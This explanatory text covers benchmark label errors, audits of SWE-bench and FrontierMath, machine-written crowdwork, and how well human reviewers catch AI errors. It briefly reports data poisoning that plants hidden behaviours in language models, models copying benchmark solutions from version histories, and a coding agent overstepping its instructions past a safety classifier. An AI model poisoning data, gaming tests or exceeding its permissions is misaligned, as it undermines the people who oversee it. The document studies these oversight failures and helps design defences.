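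The pattern of agreement among annotators can reveal Ana's accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Over many claims, Ana would agree with Ben 59% of the time and with Carl 59% of the time, but Ben and Carl would agree with each other only 52% of the time. The best explanation is that Ana identifies the right answers more reliably than the other two. Two annotators have only one rate of agreement, which can't show which of them is better, so the method needs at least three unless somebody supplies extra information.

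The calculation's weakness is its assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. If Ben and Carl went to the same bad training session, they will often agree because they make the same mistakes, and the estimates will overstate their accuracy. A project that uses the method should therefore check some of its results against evidence that none of the annotators produced.

### What a sample can establish

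Nobody can relabel a whole training set, so people check samples. If a share p of the items is defective, the chance that a random sample of n items contains at least one defect is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a sample of n labels contains no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 labels with no errors, the limit is about 1%.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect, which few people do. If the reviewer catches only a share d of defects, a share p·d of the items will look defective, and the limit rises to about 3/(n·d). For example, if a reviewer who notices 40% of wrong labels finds none in 300, the error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

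Rare items are much harder to find by random sampling. Suppose a collection of ten million photographs contains 1,000 images of abuse, or one in 10,000. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 random photographs has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to look at about 30,000. Finding one would show the team that it has a problem, but the other 999 would still be in the collection.

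Random sampling is close to useless for finding documents that an attacker has planted. Researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to give a language model a hidden behaviour. If 100 million documents include 250 planted ones, a random sample of 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of containing at least one. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 1.2 million, which would take 20,000 hours to read at a minute per document, and the reader would still have to recognise the planted document as suspicious. A team is more likely to find planted documents by checking where documents came from and searching for near-copies or strange repeated phrases, at least until attackers learn what the team searches for.

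### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

A more efficient approach is to have a model pick out the labels most likely to be wrong and have people check only those. Northcutt and colleagues did this in 2021 for ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For each set, they had a model predict labels for examples it had not been trained on, then compared its confident predictions with the given labels to estimate how many were wrong. They flagged that many examples, choosing those where the model gave another label a much higher probability than the given one.

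For most of the sets, five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then judged whether each flagged example showed the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. In two very large sets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

| Test set | Examples | Flagged by the model | Confirmed by workers | Errors as a share of the set |
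|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| 20news (forum posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |

The average error rate across all ten sets was at least 3.3%. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, but the share varied widely between sets. In MNIST they confirmed only 15 of 100, so a team that let the model overwrite every flagged label would have replaced 85 labels that the workers judged correct.

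The 3.3% is meant as a lower limit, because nobody checked the examples that the model didn't flag. However, some of the errors are debatable. A majority of workers preferred the model's label in 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet cases. In 597 cases they thought both labels applied, in 293 they thought neither did, and in 598 they reached no majority.

Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked against each other on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. But rankings could change on noisier data, because larger models had learned to reproduce the systematic labelling mistakes. They therefore scored better than smaller models on the mislabelled examples under the original labels and worse under the corrected ones. On ImageNet, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled examples rose by just 6%. A company with messy data of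 its own could easily pick the worse model without knowing it.

### Three audits in 2026

Since 2021, developers have moved to much harder tests written and reviewed by experts, but these can still contain serious flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new review of the benchmark that the 93 developers had screened. It covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

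In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. The tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and nobody audited the 362 problems outside the sample. If those 362 were all sound, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was very little left for the benchmark to measure.

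The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of these included the detail that a later version of the software had a particular parameter. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not state the requirement explicitly.

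OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher judging their reports, found that 200 of these were broken. A review by five engineers per task, who formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, found 249. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

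OpenAI has an interest in finding that tests underrate its models, but a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports independently auditing the whole set and judging 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That count covers only tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, whereas OpenAI's also includes tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The contributor had written to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

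The top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Weak tests and lucky guesses may explain some of those passes, and copying may explain more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were taking solutions from the projects' version histories.

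The largest correction was to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that a month later Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board, though *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the ranking of models stayed similar.

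### Why experts missed the faults

The original reviewers of SWE-bench Verified may have caught as many as 93% of the flawed problems, so the errors they missed don't necessarily mean they were careless. They removed about 1,160 problems, and the later audit found 82 flawed ones among those they kept. The true share caught is lower if some of the removed problems were fine, or if the audit missed some flawed ones. When most of the original problems are flawed, even a review that catches 93% of them can leave a final set in which one problem in six is flawed.

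The reviewers also had a harder job than the auditors. A reviewer who has only the description, the tests and the official fix must imagine a different correct fix, and notice that it would fail, to see that a test is too strict. OpenAI's developers were not necessarily experts in the projects they were judging. The auditors in 2026 could start from problems that a capable model kept failing.

In mathematics, the obstacle was probably time. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes peer review by expert mathematicians of problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Reading an author's solution and being convinced by it is much quicker than solving the problem from scratch, but a reader who follows the author's steps can easily accept a mistake in them. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. If the true rate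 was already 42%, those reviewers noticed roughly one error in eight. The comparison is rough, because the set grew after 2024 and Epoch may have counted errors more strictly in 2026. Still, a random sample of problems is a poor guide to the error rate if reviewers miss most of the errors.

Better models made the faults in FrontierMath visible. In 2024 no model could solve more than 2% of the problems, so when a model's answer differed from a wrong answer key, it looked like another mistake by the model. By June 2026 the best model scored 87% on the corrected version of the main set. When a model that strong repeatedly disagrees with the answer key, a person should check the key for errors.

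*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a test set was corrected over a few weeks. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote research-level questions with known answers. Several found their own mistakes when the submission form required them to write out a full solution. A language model then reviewed the questions and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, after which the mathematicians revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed 3. Later test runs led the mathematicians to correct 4 more answers. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and in the fourth case both the question's writer and the model had been wrong.

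That fourth case is a good reason to keep a person at the end of the process. An organiser who copied in the model's answers would have replaced one mistake with another and then given the model credit for it. A reviewer can use a model's disagreements with the key to decide which questions to check, but they are not independent evidence of the right answer if the same model will later take the test.

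Checking only the problems that models fail also biases an audit, because it finds questions that make scores too low and misses those that make scores too high. The February audit started from problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept bad fixes. The SWE-bench Pro audit did look for such tests. Human reviewers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. A team that wants an accurate score also has to inspect a random sample of the answers marked correct.

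A computer can do some of this checking. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a test of 68 problems whose solutions are proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. No expert has to read the proof, but somebody still has to check that the Lean version of the problem matches what the mathematician meant. An AI system translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean. Epoch says its staff are not Lean experts and is seeking further review.

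### Annotators who use language models

All the methods for combining labels assume that several people looked at the same item separately. This assumption is less safe than it used to be, because crowdworkers earn more if they work faster and a language model can answer most of their tasks in seconds.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses that a language model seemed to have written. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed such responses, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants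 on Prolific, a recruitment site for research, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

Direct measurements of language-model use vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 participants and found it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven studies and found a significantly higher share of machine-written answers in those run after 2022. These figures all cover written answers. Workers who only choose between labels may use models more or less often, and they leave much less evidence.

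Suppose Ben and Carl paste every claim into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. They will agree on every claim, so the kappa between them will be a perfect 1. A Dawid–Skene calculation would probably rate them as the two best annotators and Ana, who is right 95% of the time, as the weak one. If the agency trains a model on these labels, it will be training on another model's output while believing it has human data.

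Researchers have no reliable way to detect machine-written answers. Among the 44 who had noticed them, the most common clues were a typical AI writing style and suspiciously fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. Only five had used detection software, which is unreliable. More than half excluded the suspect answers, but 14% kept them without special treatment. Xu and Malkin found that countermeasures reduced the use of language models without necessarily improving the data, perhaps because workers who can't paste a question into a chatbot may still not want to think about it. They recommend recording keystrokes and writing questions designed to catch an AI.

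There is a case for openly using a model instead of crowdworkers to label text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers and recruited 165 crowdworkers for comparison. On both easy and hard tasks, models agreed with the original annotators about as often as those annotators agreed with each other, while the crowdworkers agreed with them consistently less. An organisation that knows a model produced its labels can at least have experts check a random sample. But a model can't replace people in opinion surveys, or in producing the ratings that developers use to teach chatbots human preferences, because the purpose of both is to collect human judgements.

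### Items without a single right label

Some disagreements remain even when annotators read carefully, follow clear guidelines and work honestly. If ten informed people read a sarcastic comment about a religion and six call it offensive, a majority vote records the comment as offensive and discards the other four opinions. A model trained on that label can't learn that the case was close. Dawid–Skene makes this worse if the same four people are repeatedly in the minority, because it treats their consistent point of view as a high error rate. Test questions used in recruitment can also count minority views as errors if the "known" answers are just what most people thought.

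Researchers often drop such items. When Northcutt and colleagues calculated corrected scores, they left out the examples on which workers could not agree on one label. That was sensible for their purpose, but the resulting scores only measure performance on clear cases, and a benefits office has to decide unclear cases too. It would learn more from a test that kept the full spread of labels, so that a model that assigns a 60% probability to the sarcastic comment being offensive scores better than one that assigns 0% or 100%.

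A wrong answer in a mathematics benchmark is still an error, because a unique answer exists and the author missed it. To tell mistakes from genuine disagreements, an adjudicator can show the annotators the evidence and each other's reasons. If one of them says "I hadn't seen the second payslip", the disagreement came from a mistake. If they all understand the facts and still disagree, the problem may lie in the rule they are applying. Suppose two annotators know that a claimant's partner stays four nights a week but disagree about whether the pair count as a couple. That is a question for whoever is responsible for the benefit rules. If the agency lets a majority of annotators answer it, they will be setting policy for later claimants, probably without realising it.

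## What reviewers of AI outputs catch and miss

Each month the housing-benefit agency's reviewers catch 80 of the model's 200 wrong decisions, but they also overturn 490 correct ones. When they overturn a decision, they are therefore mistaken about six times out of seven.

That doesn't necessarily make her a bad reviewer, because the 14% depends on the model as well as on her. If p is the model's error rate, d her catch rate and a her false alarm rate, the share of her objections that are right is:

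p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

The same caseworker would be right in 67% of her objections if the model got 20% of claims wrong, but in only 4% if it got 0.5% wrong. As models improve, a smaller share of human objections are therefore correct, even when the reviewers' skill hasn't changed. A caseworker who keeps hearing that she was wrong will probably object less often and so miss more of the errors that remain.

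### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

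One reason is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, shows how much this second effect can matter. Suppose each claim gives the caseworker some level of suspicion, and she objects when it passes a threshold. Her suspicion follows a bell curve for right decisions and the same curve, shifted upwards, for wrong ones. If she catches 40% of wrong decisions and objects to 5% of right ones, the two curves are about 1.39 standard deviations apart.

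Now her manager complains about the false alarms, and she raises her threshold until she overturns only 1% of correct decisions. She is just as good at telling right decisions from wrong ones, but her catch rate falls to 17.5%. The agency's mistakes drop from 610 a month to 263, but on its own cost figures the gain from review also drops, from $18.20 a claim to $3.54, because a missed error costs much more than a false alarm.

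A trial in which half the claims are wrong will tend to overstate the share of errors the same reviewers would catch in an office where 2% of claims are wrong.

### Following the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence, or despite seeing it. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she never opens the payslips because the model marked the income as verified. She makes an error of commission if she opens them, sees that they contradict the model and follows the model anyway. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Training may help people act on contradictions they notice without making them more likely to look for them.

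Anchoring can mislead even a reviewer who checks the output. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. Suppose a model puts a claimant's monthly income at $1,900, and a caseworker working from the documents alone would have arrived at $2,300. If she starts from the model's figure, she may find one missing payment, raise the figure to $2,050 and stop looking.

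Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

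Other professionals ignore advice that would have helped them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well their chosen applicants had done.

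Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Even so, they followed the two AIs equally. Professionals without AI favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, turned it into discrimination against women.

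Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The experiment was artificial, and employers have reasons beyond speed at arithmetic to choose an applicant. Still, the professionals rejected much of the advice and its bias affected their choices anyway, so reviewers who often reject a system's advice aren't necessarily protecting anyone from its biases.

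### When a person makes the result worse

People who both over-rely and under-rely on a system can easily end up less accurate than the system alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, gives a hypothetical example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 100 patients, both are right about 72, only the tool is right about 18, only the doctor is right about 8, and both are wrong about 2.

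If the doctor always insists on her own diagnosis, accuracy falls to 80%. She improves on the tool only if she rescues more of the 8 patients than she harms of the 18. When she and the tool disagree and one of them is right, it is usually the tool, so she needs some way of telling when to overrule it. A test result that the tool never saw would help. Her confidence in her own judgement would help only if she is more confident when she is right.

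Experimental results fit this arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with older AI systems that did not generate text. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.23 (roughly, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results). The combination did better where people were stronger than the AI, and worse where the AI was stronger.

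*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covered only generative AI and found a similar pattern in 420 mostly different papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by a g of 0.53, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

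In many of these experiments, people worked with AI rather than checking its finished output, so the averages are only indirect evidence about review. A more useful finding may be that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This was an association in an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense. A caseworker who rereads the same form as the model mostly adds a second, possibly worse, opinion, but phoning the landlord adds information the model doesn't have.

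### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Code review is easier to study because an experimenter can plant an error and see whether the reviewer fixes it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent before submitting it. They also had to get the code to pass automatic checks. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

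Each participant had six tasks. In two, the code was correct. In two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

Participants' confidence was almost no help in predicting whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where a silent defect survived, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better predictor. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

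Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so the misses were not simply a result of people clicking through. They had difficulty choosing a check that could reveal the error. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

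Dissanayake and colleagues followed the 71 tasks through the stages of a successful check:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---:|
| Any checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| A check aimed at a specific requirement | 40 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They most often missed a defect because they asked the agent to "check" its work or reran an old example, neither of which produced evidence of the defect. In five tasks, the participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

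Skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing Python seems to have helped people check Python code, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect could be much smaller than it looks.

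The overall 39% should not be used as a catch rate for programmers in general. Some participants said they checked less because nothing serious depended on the result, which may have lowered the rate. But the tasks were shorter and simpler than real code, which probably made defects easier to catch. Four of the six tasks also began with defective code, so the prevalence effect should have been weaker than in ordinary work. Which of these differences had the larger effect can't be determined from the experiment.

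### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer catches 40% of errors, adding a second who also catches 40% and works independently raises the combined catch rate to 64%, because the share of errors that both miss is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the agency's wrong decisions are easy, with a 75% chance that any given reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Each reviewer still catches 40% overall, but two reviewers now catch only about 52%. If d is the average catch rate and Var(d) is its variance from one error to another, then:

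joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − d)² − Var(d)

In this example, the variance takes 12 percentage points off the 64%.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If either reviewer can overturn a decision, the share of correct decisions they overturn rises from 5% to almost 10%, assuming their false alarms are independent. On the agency's figures, two fully independent reviewers would save $20.89 a claim, slightly more than the $18.20 from one. If the two together catch only 52% of wrong decisions, they would save $8.64 a claim, less than one reviewer alone.

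Catch rates in *Looks Fine to Me* varied widely between defects. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling error that merged back-to-back classes. If two programmers with these catch rates checked each task separately, they would fix about 59% of the defects, slightly less than the 63% expected if every defect had the average catch rate. The chance that either would fix the scheduling error would be only 16%. These estimates are rough because each task had only about a dozen participants.

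This calculation also assumes that the second programmer doesn't know what the first one decided. In an office, the second reviewer often sees a colleague's approval on the file and may reasonably spend less time on it. In Skitka's experiment, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation failed to report.

### Approval fatigue

A coding agent may ask permission before each command it runs, and a long task can involve dozens of requests. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August.

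If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they engage more with some questions than others. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different one, not because it is dangerous.

In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue may explain the difference, and so may the prevalence effect, since each additional safe prompt makes danger seem less likely.

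Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the company was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk. Someone responsible for a live customer database might read more carefully. The classifier also did somewhat worse in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. When Anthropic reported that test, it said the classifier was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

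The testers' results also show how much a person adds to an automatic check, which is rarely measured. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Adding a tired human reviewer after this classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

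### More output than anyone can review

Even attentive reviewers run out of time when work arrives faster than they can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

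The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

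The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but the number they approved without comment doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers found enough time to read twice as much code just as closely, though some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, since good code doesn't always need a comment.

The code didn't obviously get worse, which is the strongest evidence against worrying about this. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught enough errors, or perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. However, these measures are short-term and don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. The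 study also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement had a formal review by another person, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjustment for each contributor's output, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among the heaviest users of agents, the review rate was only about 50% before agents were in use and later fell below 30%, so AI probably worsened an existing habit of skipping review.

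### Losing the skill to review

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice, although the situations the machine can't handle are likely to need more skill than the routine work did. She added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and their successors may never learn those skills.

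A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths during the examination. The study looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% in the three months after.

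A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational. The doctors also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the decline. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have become less watchful because they were used to the tool pointing things out, in which case they might recover quickly without it. Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 review of automation research reports signs of weaker vigilance, pattern recognition and critical thinking among people who use AI heavily, but describes the evidence on AI agents as still emerging.

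People who have not yet learned a skill may be at greater risk. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. They lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the program without an agent.

The main objection is that people adapt. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. After the programming language FORTRAN automated this in the 1950s, they gradually stopped checking each instruction and lost a skill they no longer needed. They learned to rely on test suites and, later, on mathematical proofs that the translation was correct. The 36 programmers also showed some evidence of adapting. After they saw how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. More of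 their checks produced evidence of the defect, and they more often understood what that evidence meant.

This objection is right that not every lost skill matters. But the programmers improved after someone told them what they had missed, and ordinary reviewers rarely get that feedback. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about not getting it. The FORTRAN comparison is also imperfect, as Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge, because a coding agent has to infer what its user wants from an incomplete request. A proof that the agent followed instructions is not enough for someone who can no longer judge the result, because the instructions may have left out something important.

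### Where review works well

Review works best when reviewers have evidence besides the AI's output. In a Pennsylvania county, workers who screen calls about possible child abuse had a tool that estimated the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers also had the call itself and the family's records, so a wrong score often conflicted with what they already knew.

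A quick test can give reviewers evidence they lack. One of the 36 programmers noticed that the supplied example didn't include the same word in both capitals and lower case, tried it, and immediately found the defect. Skilled reviewers are more likely to notice what an example leaves out, and better able to interpret the test result.

Review also works well when the reviewer can try the finished product. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform whose operator built it with coding agents and had no formal training in software engineering. She could open a page, go through a booking and see whether it behaved as she wanted. She had much more trouble with what happened out of sight. Several monitors checked that steps in a backup had taken place, but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate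 only from the checks that returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, it would show 100%.

A critic, meaning an AI model that points out likely errors in another model's output, can help by directing the reviewer's attention. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that their critic caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. Pairing them works well because checking a specific reported bug is usually easier than searching the whole program. But the person may pay less attention to whatever the critic doesn't mention, and a critic from the same family as the model it checks may miss the same kinds of errors.

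The table below lists common errors roughly from easiest to hardest to detect. The order is a judgement, because the experiments used different people and tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Type of error | What the reviewer needs | Evidence on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure, such as a program that returns nothing | To look at the result | Programmers readily identified these |
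| Conflict with something the reviewer already knows | Information from outside the system | Child-welfare workers followed wrong scores less often |
| Wrong result that a simple test exposes, such as an ignored refund | To think of the test | 9 of 12 programmers fixed it |
| Plausible judgement with a wrong machine suggestion beside it | Expertise and an opinion formed separately | Radiologists were right 20–46% of the time |
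| Dangerous request among many routine ones | Sustained attention | Testers refused 13.6%, and about 5% late in a session (Anthropic) |
| Mistake that appears only in an unusual case, such as back-to-back classes | Detailed knowledge of the requirements | 1 of 12 programmers fixed it |
| Bias spread over many individually reasonable decisions | Results for whole groups | Professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally (Gaudeul and colleagues) |
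| Something that silently failed to happen, such as a usable backup | To know that it should have happened, and to test for it | Monitors and audits missed several cases (Ferris and Bonilla) |

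## What goes wrong when systems act without a human check

If the housing-benefit agency dismissed its reviewers, it would make 200 mistakes a month instead of 610. But nobody would be looking for those 200, so each would stand until a claimant complained or somebody noticed a pattern. In the meantime, a faulty rule could keep producing more mistakes. The harm depends on what the system can do by itself and who can still stop it.

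### Degrees of autonomy

Full autonomy is the far end of a range. A system moves towards it as it takes over choosing the steps, when to act and eventually the goal, and as people lose the means to stop it or undo what it has done. A thermostat has little autonomy because it controls when the boiler switches on, but a person chooses the temperature and anyone in the house can change it.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the role left to the user.

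| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user, with help from the agent on request | Control everything |
| 2. Collaborator | Both, often in parallel | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent or request changes |
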